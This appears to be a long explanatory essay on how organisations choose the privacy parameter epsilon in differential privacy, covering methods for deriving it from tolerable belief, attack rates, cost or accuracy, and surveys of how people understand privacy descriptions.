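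Releasing synthetic data without noise, a newer alternative, can still leak information about the training data even though none of the released records are real. Mitchell and colleagues trained a model on the Enron emails without differential privacy and had it write 100,000 new ones. Their attacker, who saw only the new emails, trained his own model on them. He could then tell which canaries the original model had seen and complete some of them word for word. The synthetic emails leaked much less than the original model would have, but Mitchell and colleagues reject the assumption that generated data is safe to release. Even a modest amount of noise would probably have helped.

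The argument changes if the organisation could realistically publish statistics for larger groups, let approved researchers work with the data in a secure setting, or publish nothing. A release at ε = 15 usually exposes people to more risk than any of these. It may still be worthwhile, as statistics on trafficking or disease can be, but the benefits then have to justify the added risk. Cyffers, who defends differential privacy against most of its critics, calls it dangerous to value the method merely because it opens up data that would otherwise be off limits. If the guarantee is weak, a hospital that shares its records only because they are now labelled "private" puts its patients at greater risk.

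Cyffers also argues that the burden of proof usually falls on the wrong side. People expect users of differential privacy to justify their epsilon, but accept other methods until somebody breaks them, and sometimes even after that. InstaHide, a scheme that disguises training images by mixing them together, still had promoters after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to reconstruct the images. Cyffers would require anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy to explain why the method withstands repeated use and further analysis.

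That standard is reasonable, but a large epsilon only partly meets it. Two releases at ε = 10 have a combined epsilon of at most 20. An organisation can keep track of that total, but it no longer limits an attacker much. Cyffers accepts this, and says that when careful accounting still gives a very high epsilon, the right conclusion is that nobody has yet managed to do the task privately. Developers can keep using the method in the hope of a tighter analysis, as long as they do not claim full privacy.

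She doubts that this hope is justified for some tasks. For example, an advertiser may train a model to predict who will click on an advertisement, and treat each person's click as secret. An accurate model has to reveal that secret, because the click is what it predicts. Neither a smaller epsilon nor a different method of protection resolves this conflict, so an organisation facing it has to decide whether it should make the prediction at all.

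## How can an organisation choose epsilon by argument?

Once an organisation has decided that a release is worth making, it must still choose epsilon. Many copy a value from others or raise it until the results look accurate enough. Since 2011, researchers have proposed ways to derive epsilon from quantities that people find easier to judge, such as how certain an attacker may become, how often an attack may succeed, or how much the harm would cost.

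### Starting from a tolerable belief

The belief bound also works backwards. Suppose the hospital thinks an attacker might start with a 5% suspicion that Mary has diabetes, and decides that its figures must never raise that suspicion above 20%. The prior odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526, and the highest acceptable posterior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Differential privacy lets the odds grow by a factor of at most e^ε, so

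ε = ln(0.25/0.0526) ≈ 1.56

The limit of ε = 1.56 applies to everything the hospital publishes from these records. If the hospital divides it evenly among ten counts that all depend on whether Mary has diabetes, each count gets ε = 0.156 and is off by about 6 on average. If the hospital's epsilon covers only adding or removing a record, the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε), so the limit is half as large, 0.78.

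Choosing how far one level of suspicion may rise fixes epsilon, which also sets the limit for every other level. At ε = 1.56, a 1% suspicion can rise to 4.6% and a 50% suspicion to 83%. A hospital that accepts the first increase may not accept the second.

*How Much Is Enough?* (Lee and Clifton, 2011) was an early paper to derive epsilon from how confident an organisation is willing to let an attacker become, and its example shows how much the answer can depend on what is published. Four students, Chris, Kelly, Pat and Terry, are in school years 1 to 4 and missed 1, 2, 3 and 10 days of school, respectively. Terry has been on academic probation, and the school wants to publish statistics about the other three without revealing that Terry is the one left out. The attacker knows all four records and gives each student a 25% chance of being the one left out. The school decides that the attacker's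 belief must not rise above one third.

Lee and Clifton derive a quick formula for the largest safe epsilon:

ε = (Δf/Δv) × ln((n − 1)ρ/(1 − ρ))

Here n is the number of students, ρ is the tolerated belief, Δf is the most that one student can change the statistic, and Δv is the largest difference between the statistics of the groups the attacker considers possible. The formula is cautious, so they also describe a search for the exact limit. OpenMined's *Choosing Epsilon for Differential Privacy* reproduces their example in code and reports one misprinted number. For three statistics, the two methods give:

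| Published statistic | ε from the formula | ε from an exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Mean days absent | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Mean school year | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Median days absent | 1.62 | 2.77 |

The tolerated belief is the same in every row, but the school can use an epsilon six times as large for the median as for the mean of the same numbers. The median is 2 if the missing student is Terry or Pat, and 3 if it is Chris or Kelly. So the attacker can never learn from the published median which student within a pair is missing, however little noise the school adds.

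The larger value is safe only as long as the school publishes nothing else. If it later released the mean, the attacker could separate the students in each pair. Lee and Clifton acknowledge that their method requires knowing in advance which statistic will be published and everyone who might be in the data. One unusual person can also change the epsilon it gives. They imagine Purdue University publishing the average distance travelled by a shortlist of distinguished graduates, when some Purdue graduates have been to the Moon.

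### A limit for every suspicion

The belief bound holds for any statistic, so an organisation can avoid these problems by relying on the bound alone. In *Prior-itizing Privacy*, Kazan and Reiter (2023) ask a statistical agency to write down a risk profile, which gives the highest posterior belief it would accept for each prior belief. For each pair, the agency calculates the largest epsilon that keeps the posterior within that limit, then uses the smallest of these values. The calculation doesn't use the data, so it consumes none of the privacy budget.

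For example, an agency might let an attacker's suspicion that someone is in the data grow tenfold if it starts at 0.1%, but only by a factor of 1.2, to 48%, if it starts at 40%. The first limit allows ε = 2.31 and the second allows only 0.33. The agency has to use 0.33 to meet both limits, even if it worries much more about attackers who start with small suspicions.

In another of their examples, a healthcare provider has a dataset of people with a particular cancer, so the secret is whether someone is in the data. If an attacker initially thinks there is less than a 3.3% chance that a person is in it, the provider allows that estimate to rise to 10%. Higher estimates may triple. This limit is strictest for an attacker who starts at 3.3%, which gives ε = 1.17. A simpler rule, that no belief about anyone's presence or record may more than triple, would give ε = (ln 3)/2, or 0.55. Most of the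 difference comes from protecting only presence, because a tripling rule for presence alone already gives 1.10.

The choice of ε depends just as much on what the attacker already knows. Suppose the agency instead surveys 5% of a region and asks people whether they have the cancer. With the same limits, ε can be 1.16 if the attacker does not know whether Mary took part, but only 0.59 if he knows she did, perhaps because he saw the interviewer at her door. Someone at the agency must decide which attacker to plan for, because the mathematics does not determine it.

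The method also assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on Mary's record. That assumption fails for infectious diseases and for members of a household. Kazan and Reiter say that when it does not hold, a release can raise the relative risk without limit.

Their profiles compare the attacker's belief with what he thought beforehand. Kifer and colleagues rejected that comparison because it also counts what he would have learned without Mary's data. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, replace it with a ratio. They divide the attacker's odds that Mary has a condition if she is in the data by his odds if she is not. A release can multiply this ratio by at most e^(2ε), so an agency that tolerates a factor of B should use

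ε = ½ ln B

They illustrate this with a study of the genetics of Crohn's disease. About half of its 1,095 participants had the disease, compared with about 1 person in 800 (0.125%) in the population. An attacker who knows this and learns that Mary took part raises his estimate of the probability that she has the disease from 0.125% to 50% before he sees any results. Pathiraja and Reiter's example profile allows the results to raise his odds by a factor of 5, from 50% to at most 83%, which gives ε = 0.805. Another attacker does not know how common the disease is and assumes 50% whether or not Mary took part. The profile allows his odds to rise by a factor of 2, to at most 67%, which gives ε = 0.347. To satisfy the profile for every attacker, the agency would use the smaller value, 0.347.

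This value comes from planning for an attacker who believes that half the population has Crohn's disease. That is cautious, and an agency that thought such an attacker implausible could defend an epsilon more than twice as large. The greatest danger to Mary in this study is that someone finds out she took part, and no choice of epsilon prevents that if the list of participants leaks.

### Starting from a tolerable attack

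An organisation can also limit how many members of a dataset a membership attack can find at a given false positive rate. The usual practice is to choose epsilon and delta first and then work out which attack rates those values allow. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find the smallest amount of noise that keeps the attack within the limit, without first choosing epsilon.

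Suppose the hospital publishes one count with Gaussian noise, and decides that an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members may find at most 10% of members. If it works through epsilon, it uses the bound for a single pair, e^ε × 0.01 + δ = 0.10, and gets ε = 2.3 at δ = 10^(−5). If it works from the trade-off curve of Gaussian noise, it needs

μ = Φ^(−1)(0.10) − Φ^(−1)(0.01) = −1.28 + 2.33 ≈ 1.04

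and the standard deviation of the noise is 1/μ.

| How the hospital sets the noise | Standard deviation | ε at δ = 10^(−5) | Members the best attack finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through epsilon and delta | 1.76 | 2.3 | 3.9% |
| Directly from the attack rate | 0.96 | 4.6 | 10% |

If the hospital converts its chosen level of protection into an epsilon and sets the noise from that, it adds nearly twice as much noise and gives patients more protection than it had decided on. The direct method gives exactly the protection the hospital wanted, but the hospital then has to publish an epsilon twice as large. Readers who judge by epsilon alone will think the hospital has been careless.

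DP-SGD has no such short formula, so Kulynych and colleagues calculate the trade-off curve numerically. Each calculation takes about half a second, and finding the right noise for a run of 10,000 updates takes about a minute on ordinary hardware. In their simulations, the direct method cut the noise by up to half. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify text sentiment, accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points at the same limit on attacks.

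Kulynych and colleagues warn against one version of this method, in which an organisation limits only the attacker's advantage, which is his true positive rate minus his false positive rate. This can reduce the noise by a factor of up to 3.5, but it controls only the largest gap between the two rates. Suppose the limit is 50 points, so that if a fair coin decides whether someone is a member, the attacker guesses correctly at most 75% of the time. Under the pure epsilon that meets this limit, ln 3, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of non-members finds at most 30% of members. Some procedures that meet the limit directly would let him find 60%. The increase is smaller for Gaussian noise, but Kulynych and colleagues still recommend fixing a low false positive rate and limiting the true positive rate at that point.

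They leave open which rates an organisation should accept, and ask whether the 5% false positive rate that scientists traditionally tolerate would fit data protection law. The right rates also depend on whether the attacker is looking for many people or already suspects one. If an attacker can flag at most 10% of patients while wrongly flagging 1% of other people, then searching a list of 100,000 people for 100 patients would flag about 10 patients and 999 others, so only 1% of his flags would be right. But if he already thought there was a 50% chance that Mary was a patient, a flag would raise his belief to 91%. An organisation that chose its rates with the first attacker in mind would give Mary little protection from the second.

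### Starting from money

The attacker's beliefs and error rates do not show how much harm he could do. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, account for harm by imagining a researcher who has to pay people to take part in a study.

Let E be the cost a person expects from privacy-related harm if she stays out of the study, which is the chance of each bad event multiplied by what it would cost her. If she takes part, her expected cost can rise to at most e^ε × E. A rational person will therefore take part for a payment of (e^ε − 1) × E. With N participants and a budget of B, the researcher needs

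N × (e^ε − 1) × E ≤ B

This puts a ceiling on epsilon. The accuracy the researcher needs puts a floor under it, since a smaller epsilon means more noise.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of people with some trait from 10,000 participants. She has $100,000 to pay them and thinks E is $50, equivalent to a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000. She can pay each person $10, so e^ε − 1 can be at most 0.2 and ε at most 0.18. If she wants the noise to change the estimated share by no more than half a percentage point on average, ε must be at least 0.02. Any value from 0.02 to 0.18 meets both requirements. At 0.02, she would owe each person about $1, or about $10,000 in total.

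Hsu and colleagues point out that a private study can therefore be cheaper than one without protection. It needs more participants to make up for the noise, but each of them faces less risk and should ask for less money. With the same budget, the private study can also be more accurate.

The answer depends heavily on E, which nobody knows. If E were $1,000 in the example, the ceiling would fall to 0.01, below the floor, so no epsilon would work. People worry about different things, and someone who has already taken part in other studies may face a higher cost to begin with. The researcher can't pay each person a different amount based on their own concerns, because the amount might reveal something private. She has to pay everyone enough to persuade the most worried person, or the sample will leave out people with the most to lose.

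It is also unclear which harms to count. Hsu and colleagues note that participants will demand far too much compensation if they count events that the results cannot affect, such as an asteroid impact. They suggest that the law might one day define which harms a study is responsible for, as it already defines other liabilities.

The model fits best where people can refuse. It fits less well for website visitors, who may not know that their data is being collected, or census respondents, who are legally required to answer. In 2019 the economists John Abowd and Ian Schmutte proposed treating epsilon for official statistics as a social choice, because everyone receives the same statistics and the same epsilon and nobody can choose their own level of either. In their model, an agency should lower epsilon until the benefit of a little more privacy, added up over the whole population, equals the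 loss from slightly worse statistics. The agency would need to know how much people value privacy and accuracy, and Abowd and Schmutte concluded that better estimates of this were needed.

### Starting from the people in the data

Epsilon applies to everyone who could be in a dataset, but the person in charge of the dataset can see who is actually in it. Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, propose showing that person how exposed each individual would be at different values of epsilon.

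The indicator for a single count with Laplace noise is the amount by which removing someone's record would change the true count, plus 1/ε. In a dataset of three patients where only patient C has a disease, removing C changes the count by 1 and removing either of the others doesn't change it. At ε = 1 the indicators are 2 for C and 1 for the others, so C stands out. At ε = 0.1 the indicators are 11 and 10, and at ε = 0.01 they are 101 and 100. The data holder chooses how close the lowest indicator must be to the highest. If the lowest must be at least 90% of the highest, ε = 0.1 is small enough.

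To test whether this helps, they recruited 100 people online with degrees in computing or mathematics, and kept the 56 who passed a quiz on differential privacy. Each participant chose an epsilon between 0.5 and 5 for two queries about a census dataset. Everyone saw how accurate the results would be at each value, and 27 people also saw the range of the risk indicators. For both queries, 19 of those 27 chose 1.5 or 2, while the other 29 people's choices were more spread out.

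This is evidence that the indicator makes choices more consistent, but a group can agree on a bad value. The range of the indicators narrows visibly at around 1.5 or 2, and the participants may have chosen the point where the picture changed. When Zhu and Castro Fernandez showed 20 other people the same information as histograms, eight of them chose values between 3.5 and 4.5 for one of the queries. They may have seen that most individuals were safe and paid less attention to the few who were not.

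An epsilon chosen this way depends on the data, so publishing it can reveal something about the data. Zhu and Castro Fernandez therefore have the data holder keep the value secret. They argue that the published result then has the usual guarantee, but the size of the noise can still reveal the value.

Suppose Mary is the only patient at a hospital with a rare disease. The hospital tries values of epsilon from 10 downwards and applies the 90% rule. With Mary in the data, it chooses ε = 0.1 and publishes 1 plus noise that averages 10 in size. Without her, no patient stands out at any epsilon, so it chooses 10 and publishes 0 plus noise that averages only 0.1. The published figure is more than 2 away from zero 82% of the time with Mary in the data, and about once in 485 million times without her. An attacker who sees a figure of 7 can be practically certain that she is there, even without knowing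 the epsilon. The whole procedure therefore doesn't satisfy differential privacy even at ε = 10, the largest value the hospital tried.

They also offer a version that adds noise when testing the candidate values and counts the test towards the total epsilon, at ε = 1 in their experiments. This is sounder, but the test can be too noisy to be useful. On a dataset of 48,842 people, changing the required strictness made little difference to the epsilon the test chose, except sometimes at the loosest setting. The test's noise was several times larger than even the loosest threshold.

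An organisation can leak information in the same way if it tries several values of epsilon on its real data and keeps the one whose results look best. It can avoid this by choosing epsilon before it looks at the data, by practising on similar public data, as Hod and Canetti did with American birth records, or by counting the trials against its privacy budget.

### Starting from the accuracy needed

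Many organisations already begin with accuracy when choosing epsilon. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026), written at Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office, turns this habit into a procedure. The organisation first works out the most noise it can add without undermining its conclusions. It then calculates what an attacker could still do with that much noise, and decides whether the benefits of the release justify the risk.

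His example is a study that tests whether the average of values between 0 and 1 is above zero, and publishes that average with Gaussian noise. He looks for the smallest μ at which the noise makes the test at most 1% less reliable. The last column converts his values of μ into attack rates.

| People in the study | Smallest μ | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.9 | Practically all |
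| 100 | 0.28 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.048 | 1.1% |

A study of 500 people can have strong privacy with almost no loss in its chance of detecting an effect, because each person changes the average only slightly. A study of 15 cannot, even if the researchers accept a somewhat lower chance of detection. If the true average is 0.2 and they test at the 1% significance level, the study of 15 has a 78% chance of detecting the effect without any noise. Accepting a 70% chance would bring μ down to about 2.4, and an attacker could still find up to 54% of the participants.

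De Fondeville recommends planning the accuracy as if the data did not exist yet, the way researchers plan an experiment. They can take plausible values from public sources and assume the worst where they are unsure. For a yes-or-no question, they can assume a variance of 0.25, the highest possible. Planning this way reveals nothing about the people in the data and stops researchers from adjusting the analysis to get the result they want. If they need information found only in the data, such as the number of records, they can use a small part of the privacy budget for a noisy estimate.

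This procedure always produces a number, so it protects people only if the organisation is prepared to reject that number. One way to prepare is to set a ceiling from a tolerable belief before calculating accuracy. Suppose the hospital has set its ceiling at 1.56 and wants 95% of the errors in a count to be below 2, which requires ε = 1.5. It can publish one such count. Ten counts that all depend on the same diagnosis would need ε = 15, far above the ceiling. The hospital would have to publish fewer counts, accept more error, combine small areas, or argue openly for a higher ceiling.

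### Is choosing epsilon the real problem?

Each of these methods ends with a judgement that someone has to make without a formula. Cyffers argues that any serious method of protecting data runs into the same difficulty, and that we should therefore stop treating the choice of epsilon as a flaw in differential privacy.

Part of her argument is that privacy depends on context. Whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on who sends it, whom it concerns, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender shares it, and no single number can include all of that. People are also bad at judging probabilities, so they should not expect to know by instinct which epsilon is right. She compares epsilon to a classifier's accuracy. Most people could not say how accurate a medical test needs to be, but nobody concludes that researchers should stop measuring accuracy.

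Cyffers also thinks people pay too much attention to the exact value. She worries about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Researchers can report a smaller epsilon by changing what it covers. They can train a model on "public" data that overlap with the private data and count only the later training on the private part, or declare a person's diagnosis private but not the health records that predict it. They can also report the central value instead of the local one, which for Gaussian noise divides epsilon by roughly the square root of the number of participants. She prefers an honest large value, and says the order of magnitude matters more than the exact figure.

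She is right that rival methods have the same problem, and her warning about smaller numbers applies to many of the cases where a published epsilon left out part of the process or covered only one event.

Her claim that the difficulty does not come from differential privacy itself is harder to defend. Hsu and colleagues trace it to the definition's simplicity. A single parameter has to stand for what the researcher needs, what each participant might lose and what each should receive in return, so anyone who wants to judge it must first separate these. Lee and Clifton's student example shows another part of the difficulty that comes from epsilon itself. The school had already decided that, for privacy, nobody's belief should exceed one third, but it still could not choose epsilon without knowing the statistic.

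Cyffers accepts that researchers should use more precise measures internally, but wants them to convert the result to epsilon and delta for publication, and is not worried if the conversion is a little loose. Kulynych and colleagues found that it can be very loose, and that an organisation can lose a great deal of accuracy if it chooses its noise to meet a single target pair of epsilon and delta values. Publishing a pair does not reduce accuracy if the organisation chose the noise some other way, but readers who see only the pair will still overestimate the risk.

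Knowing the order of magnitude is also not enough in the range where most disputes arise. Epsilon is an exponent, so although 2 and 8 are of the same order, an epsilon of 2 allows a 5% suspicion to rise to 28%, while an epsilon of 8 allows it to rise to 99.4%. Cyffers has a good counterargument for some cases. If a phone reports one of 3,790 emoji by randomised response, it needs an epsilon of 9.33 to send the true one 75% of the time, so a value that looks alarming gives about the same protection as the coin survey does for a yes-or-no question. But, as with the words that Gboard collects, this argument fails if an attacker has narrowed the choice to two. The phone reports one of those two about 75% of the time, and the attacker can then be more than 99.99% sure that it is the right one.

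Cyffers believes that researchers already know enough to give organisations sufficient guidance. Researchers can supply the conversions, but they cannot say how much an agency should let a suspicion grow, and the values in these papers are invented illustrations. An organisation that has already chosen ε = 8 for accuracy can still run the first calculation in reverse. Its guarantee allows a 5% suspicion about one of its patients to rise to as much as 99.4%, and it can ask whether its managers would sign a statement saying so. If they would not, the organisation needs a smaller epsilon, or evidence about the noise and the likely attackers that shows why the bound overstates the danger.

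## What do the people whose data are used understand?

A hospital's managers may sign a statement about the risk to patients, but the patients bear that risk, and most of them will never see the value of epsilon. At best, the hospital tells them in a sentence or two that it uses differential privacy. Several groups of researchers have tested what people conclude from such sentences, and whether a better explanation could help them understand how much protection they get.

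### What people expect from a description

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic papers. They sorted these into six themes and chose or wrote one short example of each. One example describes the method as "the gold standard in data privacy and protection", and another says that people face "almost no risk by joining the dataset". None of the six mentions epsilon or says whether the organisation sees the raw data.

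They then surveyed 1,208 Americans online. Each person imagined either giving their salary to a pay-transparency campaign or letting a doctor pass their medical records to a research charity. Some read nothing about privacy and the rest read one of the six descriptions. Everyone then said whether their information could leak through, for example, a hack, a court order or a published chart.

The descriptions of differential privacy made people expect more protection. The odds of expecting safety from hackers were 2.6 times as high among people who read "almost no risk" as among those who read no description. That expectation would be correct under the local model, but under the central model a hacker could steal the real data. Of the six leaks in the survey, a typical central system prevents only the leak through published charts.

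In a separate survey of 1,216 people, 41% wanted to know more about that leak before sharing their data. More asked about data reaching other organisations (60%), the organisation itself (55%) or hackers (52%). So the central model mainly prevents a leak that fewer than half of the respondents asked about, while the descriptions lead people to expect protection from the leaks that more of them asked about.

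None of the six descriptions of differential privacy made people clearly more willing to share. Cummings and colleagues suggest that a description helps only if it addresses the leak a particular person fears, which a single general sentence seldom does. The surveys asked about imaginary situations, and the online workers who answered were younger and better educated than Americans as a whole.

### Definitions and consequences

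*Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users’ Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already compared descriptions of the central and local models. The participants, also American online workers, imagined installing a health app and decided which personal facts it could send to its server.

When people read only definitions, they allowed this for 54% of the questions under the central model and 50% under the local one, although the local model protects them better. When they were told whether the protection depended on trusting the company, the figures were 53% for the central model and 59% for the local one.

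In the last of their four experiments, 540 people read a description and answered questions about it while it was still available on the screen. The table gives the share who correctly said what three kinds of outsider or insider could learn.

| What the description explained | Model | Attackers | The company's employees | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The definition | Central | 19% | 28% | 52% |
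| The definition | Local | 26% | 27% | 32% |
| What a data breach would expose | Central | 87% | 41% | 52% |
| What a data breach would expose | Local | 77% | 40% | 51% |
| Where the data go | Central | 51% | 48% | 59% |
| Where the data go | Local | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People mostly learned what the text told them outright. Those who read a sentence about breaches learned about attackers but much less about employees. In an earlier experiment, only 13% of participants rated the description they read as hard to understand, and participants most often marked the words "noise" and "random" as difficult. *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises organisations to state the implications explicitly and in concrete terms.

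Unlike Cummings and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues found that mentioning differential privacy made people more willing to share sensitive facts. But they repeated the description to anyone who failed a comprehension question and excluded people who still got it wrong at the end, so their result applies to people who have read and understood an explanation. The result from Cummings and colleagues is probably closer to what happens when someone skims a notice in an app.

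### Explaining epsilon itself

These descriptions would be the same at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 10. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tried to explain ε itself. They asked 963 Americans to imagine that their company was surveying staff on whether they felt adequately supported by their manager. In the scenario, the respondent wants to say no, all their colleagues will say yes, and the manager may retaliate against anyone who complains. The manager will see only the number of "no" answers, with Laplace noise added.

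Each respondent saw one of three explanations, at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4. The first gave the odds in words. At ε = 0.5, it amounts to this:

> Your manager will receive one report, and the company will have changed the number in it at random. If you stay out of the survey, 39 of every 100 reports the company might send would lead your manager to think you answered "no". If you take part and answer "no", 61 of every 100 would.

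The second explanation added a grid of 100 small icons, with 39 or 61 filled in. The third listed five reports the manager might receive if the respondent took part and five if they did not, without giving odds. Some of the reports contained negative or fractional numbers.

Nanayakkara and colleagues calculate the odds by assuming that the manager starts undecided and guesses "no" whenever the reported number is above one half. The last row uses the same calculation for a value they did not test.

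| ε | Reports that suggest "no" if you stay out | Reports that suggest "no" if you take part and say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 in 100 | 52 in 100 |
| 0.5 | 39 in 100 | 61 in 100 |
| 2 | 18 in 100 | 82 in 100 |
| 4 | 7 in 100 | 93 in 100 |
| 10 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | More than 99 in 100 |

Two other groups served as controls. One read that the manager would learn the true count, and the other read a description of differential privacy, adapted from Xiong and colleagues, that left out epsilon. The next table compares the odds of a better answer, or of sharing, with the odds in a control group.

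| Explanation | Understood the risk (against no protection) | Felt they had enough information (against no epsilon) | Felt confident deciding (against either control) | Would share (against no epsilon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds in words | No clear difference | 1.8 times | No clear difference | Over 2 times |
| Odds in pictures | 2.4 times | 1.7 times | No clear difference | Nearly 2 times |
| Sample reports | 0.3 times | No clear difference | No clear difference | Nearly 4 times |

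Respondents understood best when they saw pictures of the odds. The researchers measured understanding with two true-or-false questions. One was whether answering "no" would make the manager more than twice as likely to suspect that answer, which is true at ε = 2 and false at ε = 0.5. Both odds formats did far better than the sample reports. Some respondents who saw the sample reports asked for the probability that the number would come out too high, which the odds formats would have given them.

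None of the explanations made people more confident in their decision than the control groups were, and none made people feel they understood the protection better than a description without epsilon did. People who worried most about retaliation were less confident whichever explanation they read. That may be reasonable, since knowing the odds of a bad outcome does not make the choice easier.

People who saw the sample reports understood the risk least and were the most willing to share their data. An organisation that chose among the three explanations by how many people agreed to take part would pick the one that left people with the poorest understanding of the risk.

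Willingness to share also fell as epsilon rose, with the odds dropping by about 19% for each extra unit. If that rate holds over the whole range, the odds at ε = 4 were a little under half of those at ε = 0.1. So people responded to the strength of the guarantee when someone explained it to them. Some would have answered anyway, because they refused to lie or hoped the survey would improve conditions for their colleagues.

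The study tested one imaginary workplace, one kind of question and a single count. The odds can also mislead when the manager already leans towards one answer. Suppose the manager thinks there is only a 10% chance that the employee would say "no". At ε = 2, no report could raise that above about 45%, so "no" would never become the more likely answer. The explanation would then give odds of 0 in 100 whether or not the employee took part, which looks safe even though the manager's suspicion could have more than quadrupled. An organisation using this format for rare traits would do better to state how high the suspicion can go.

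### What medicine offers

Nanayakkara and colleagues based much of their design on research on how doctors explain risks. People reason better about "10 out of 100" than about percentages. They also need the same denominator throughout, because some judge 1 in 10 to be less likely than 10 in 100. Grids of icons sometimes help people who are bad with numbers.

Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, combined formats borrowed from medicine with a model of the risk under differential privacy to explain the privacy of mobility data, such as records of people's trips. Mehner, Nuñez von Voigt and Tschorsch (2021), in *Towards Explaining Epsilon*, tried to restate epsilon as a worst-case risk that engineers and the people in the data could follow. Numerical formats can help people understand, but Franzen and colleagues found that people with weak number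 skills struggled with them. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that numeracy mattered.

The two groups also chose different comparisons. Franzen and colleagues compare the risk of sharing data with the risk if nobody's data were collected. Nanayakkara and colleagues compare it with the risk if one person stays out and everyone else takes part. In Dwork's parable, a smoker's premiums rise because of what a study finds about smokers in general. Franzen's comparison would include that rise and so help her judge whether the study as a whole is bad for her. Nanayakkara's comparison leaves it out, which fits her choice of whether to take part, since a single participant can rarely stop a study.

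In another experiment, reported in *Visualizing Differential Privacy*, 367 online participants understood the mechanism and its implications better from still or moving infographics than from text. The infographics also made participants more willing to share very sensitive information, whether or not the graphics showed the privacy budget. A comparison with a blurred photograph can convey that more noise means more privacy and less accuracy, but, as Nanayakkara and colleagues point out, people cannot learn from it what a particular epsilon does.

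### Reassuring words and weak guarantees

"Privacy theatre" means measures that give people the "feeling of improved privacy while doing little or nothing to actually improve privacy". Differential privacy can be used this way when epsilon is large. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) tested whether vague explanations persuade people to share data they would otherwise keep private, in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy*.

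The participants believed they were making a real choice. The researchers asked to check which of 200 websites each person had visited in the past year, and said a program would change some of the answers at random before the list left the person's browser. The researchers collected no browsing data, and told everyone so afterwards.

They used three settings. The last two columns below give the results of the randomised response and belief formulas for a single website, assuming an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion and ignores the other sites.

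| Answers changed | ε for the whole list | ε for one website | Highest belief that someone visited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 2 of 200) | 920 | 4.6 | 92% |
| 25% (about 50 of 200) | 220 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 49% (about 98 of 200) | 9 | 0.04 | 10.4% |

(The totals are rounded up, so a sum just over 8 appears as 9.) The setting in the middle row protects each answer exactly as well as the coin survey does. A participant could easily understand "we will change a quarter of your answers", while a total of 220 would mean nothing to most people and would alarm a specialist. This explanation works only in the local model, because a central system has no such fraction to report.

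Smart and colleagues wrote explanations of about 160 words that stated how many answers would change, and compared the best of them with standard industry descriptions. The explanations had little effect, although the researchers had expected clear ones to make people less willing to share when the protection was poor. Fewer than a quarter of participants changed their minds after reading about the protection. Most had already decided, many because they trusted or distrusted the research team or felt they had nothing to hide. Participants also overestimated how well they understood the explanations, and a surprising number did not realise that the method protects them from anyone who sees the data, not just from hackers.

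A reassuring explanation does not seem to persuade many people to share data they would otherwise have withheld, but an honest one does not seem to protect people much either. The workplace study, by contrast, found that people do respond to epsilon. The results may differ because its respondents had just read that their manager might punish them, whereas sending a browsing list to a university team carries no such obvious risk. The workplace decision was also hypothetical. An explanation of epsilon probably matters most where people can already picture who would use the data against them.

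### People who choose the value

People who can set the noise themselves do not always see it as a privacy choice. Xiong and colleagues describe an experiment by Brooke Bullek and her co-workers in which participants answered sensitive questions by randomised response at three noise levels, then picked one level for a final, very sensitive question. Three-quarters chose the most noise, but 20% chose the least, and some of them explained that they wanted to answer truthfully and that random noise felt like lying.

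Managers, analysts and data custodians usually set epsilon, rather than members of the public, and they usually have little help. Researchers have built tools to help them choose, most of which show how accuracy or risk changes as the user adjusts epsilon.

Nanayakkara worked on ViP, a tool for choosing epsilon that displays accuracy and disclosure risk together. She and her co-authors reported in 2022 that 16 researchers with little or no background in differential privacy used both ViP and a simpler control. With ViP, they more often judged correctly where a noisy figure was likely to fall. That skill helps in choosing epsilon, but it mostly concerns accuracy. In the experiment by Zhu and Castro Fernandez, showing people how exposed individuals were made their choices more alike, though not necessarily safer. Nobody has shown that people who choose with a tool pick values that would satisfy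 the people in the data.

Analysts who receive the published data tend to care about whether they can do their work with it. Dibia and colleagues cite a survey by Williams and co-authors in which economists knew little about differential privacy, were not convinced that anyone needed it, and were unsure how to tell whether a release was accurate enough. The interviewers in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) had people analyse two sets of Wikipedia page views, one with differential privacy and one without, then asked whether the protections ruled out any analysis they wanted to do. An organisation that consults only its data users will hear a lot about noise in the data but little about the privacy risk to the people it describes.

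Lawyers and ethics boards need a different kind of help, because they have to judge whether a release is acceptable. *Epsilon-Differential Privacy, and a Two-Step Test for Quantifying Reidentification Risk* (Reitinger and Deshpande, 2023) proposes a test for when people who hold legally protected data may share it. Dibia and colleagues found plenty of legal analysis of this kind, but concluded that researchers still need to study how to explain guarantees to legal and regulatory staff. The experiments with odds and pictures tested online volunteers, but an ethics board that receives an application listing "ε = 8" would probably gain as much from the table of odds, and could ask the applicant to supply one.

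### Consent to a number nobody can read

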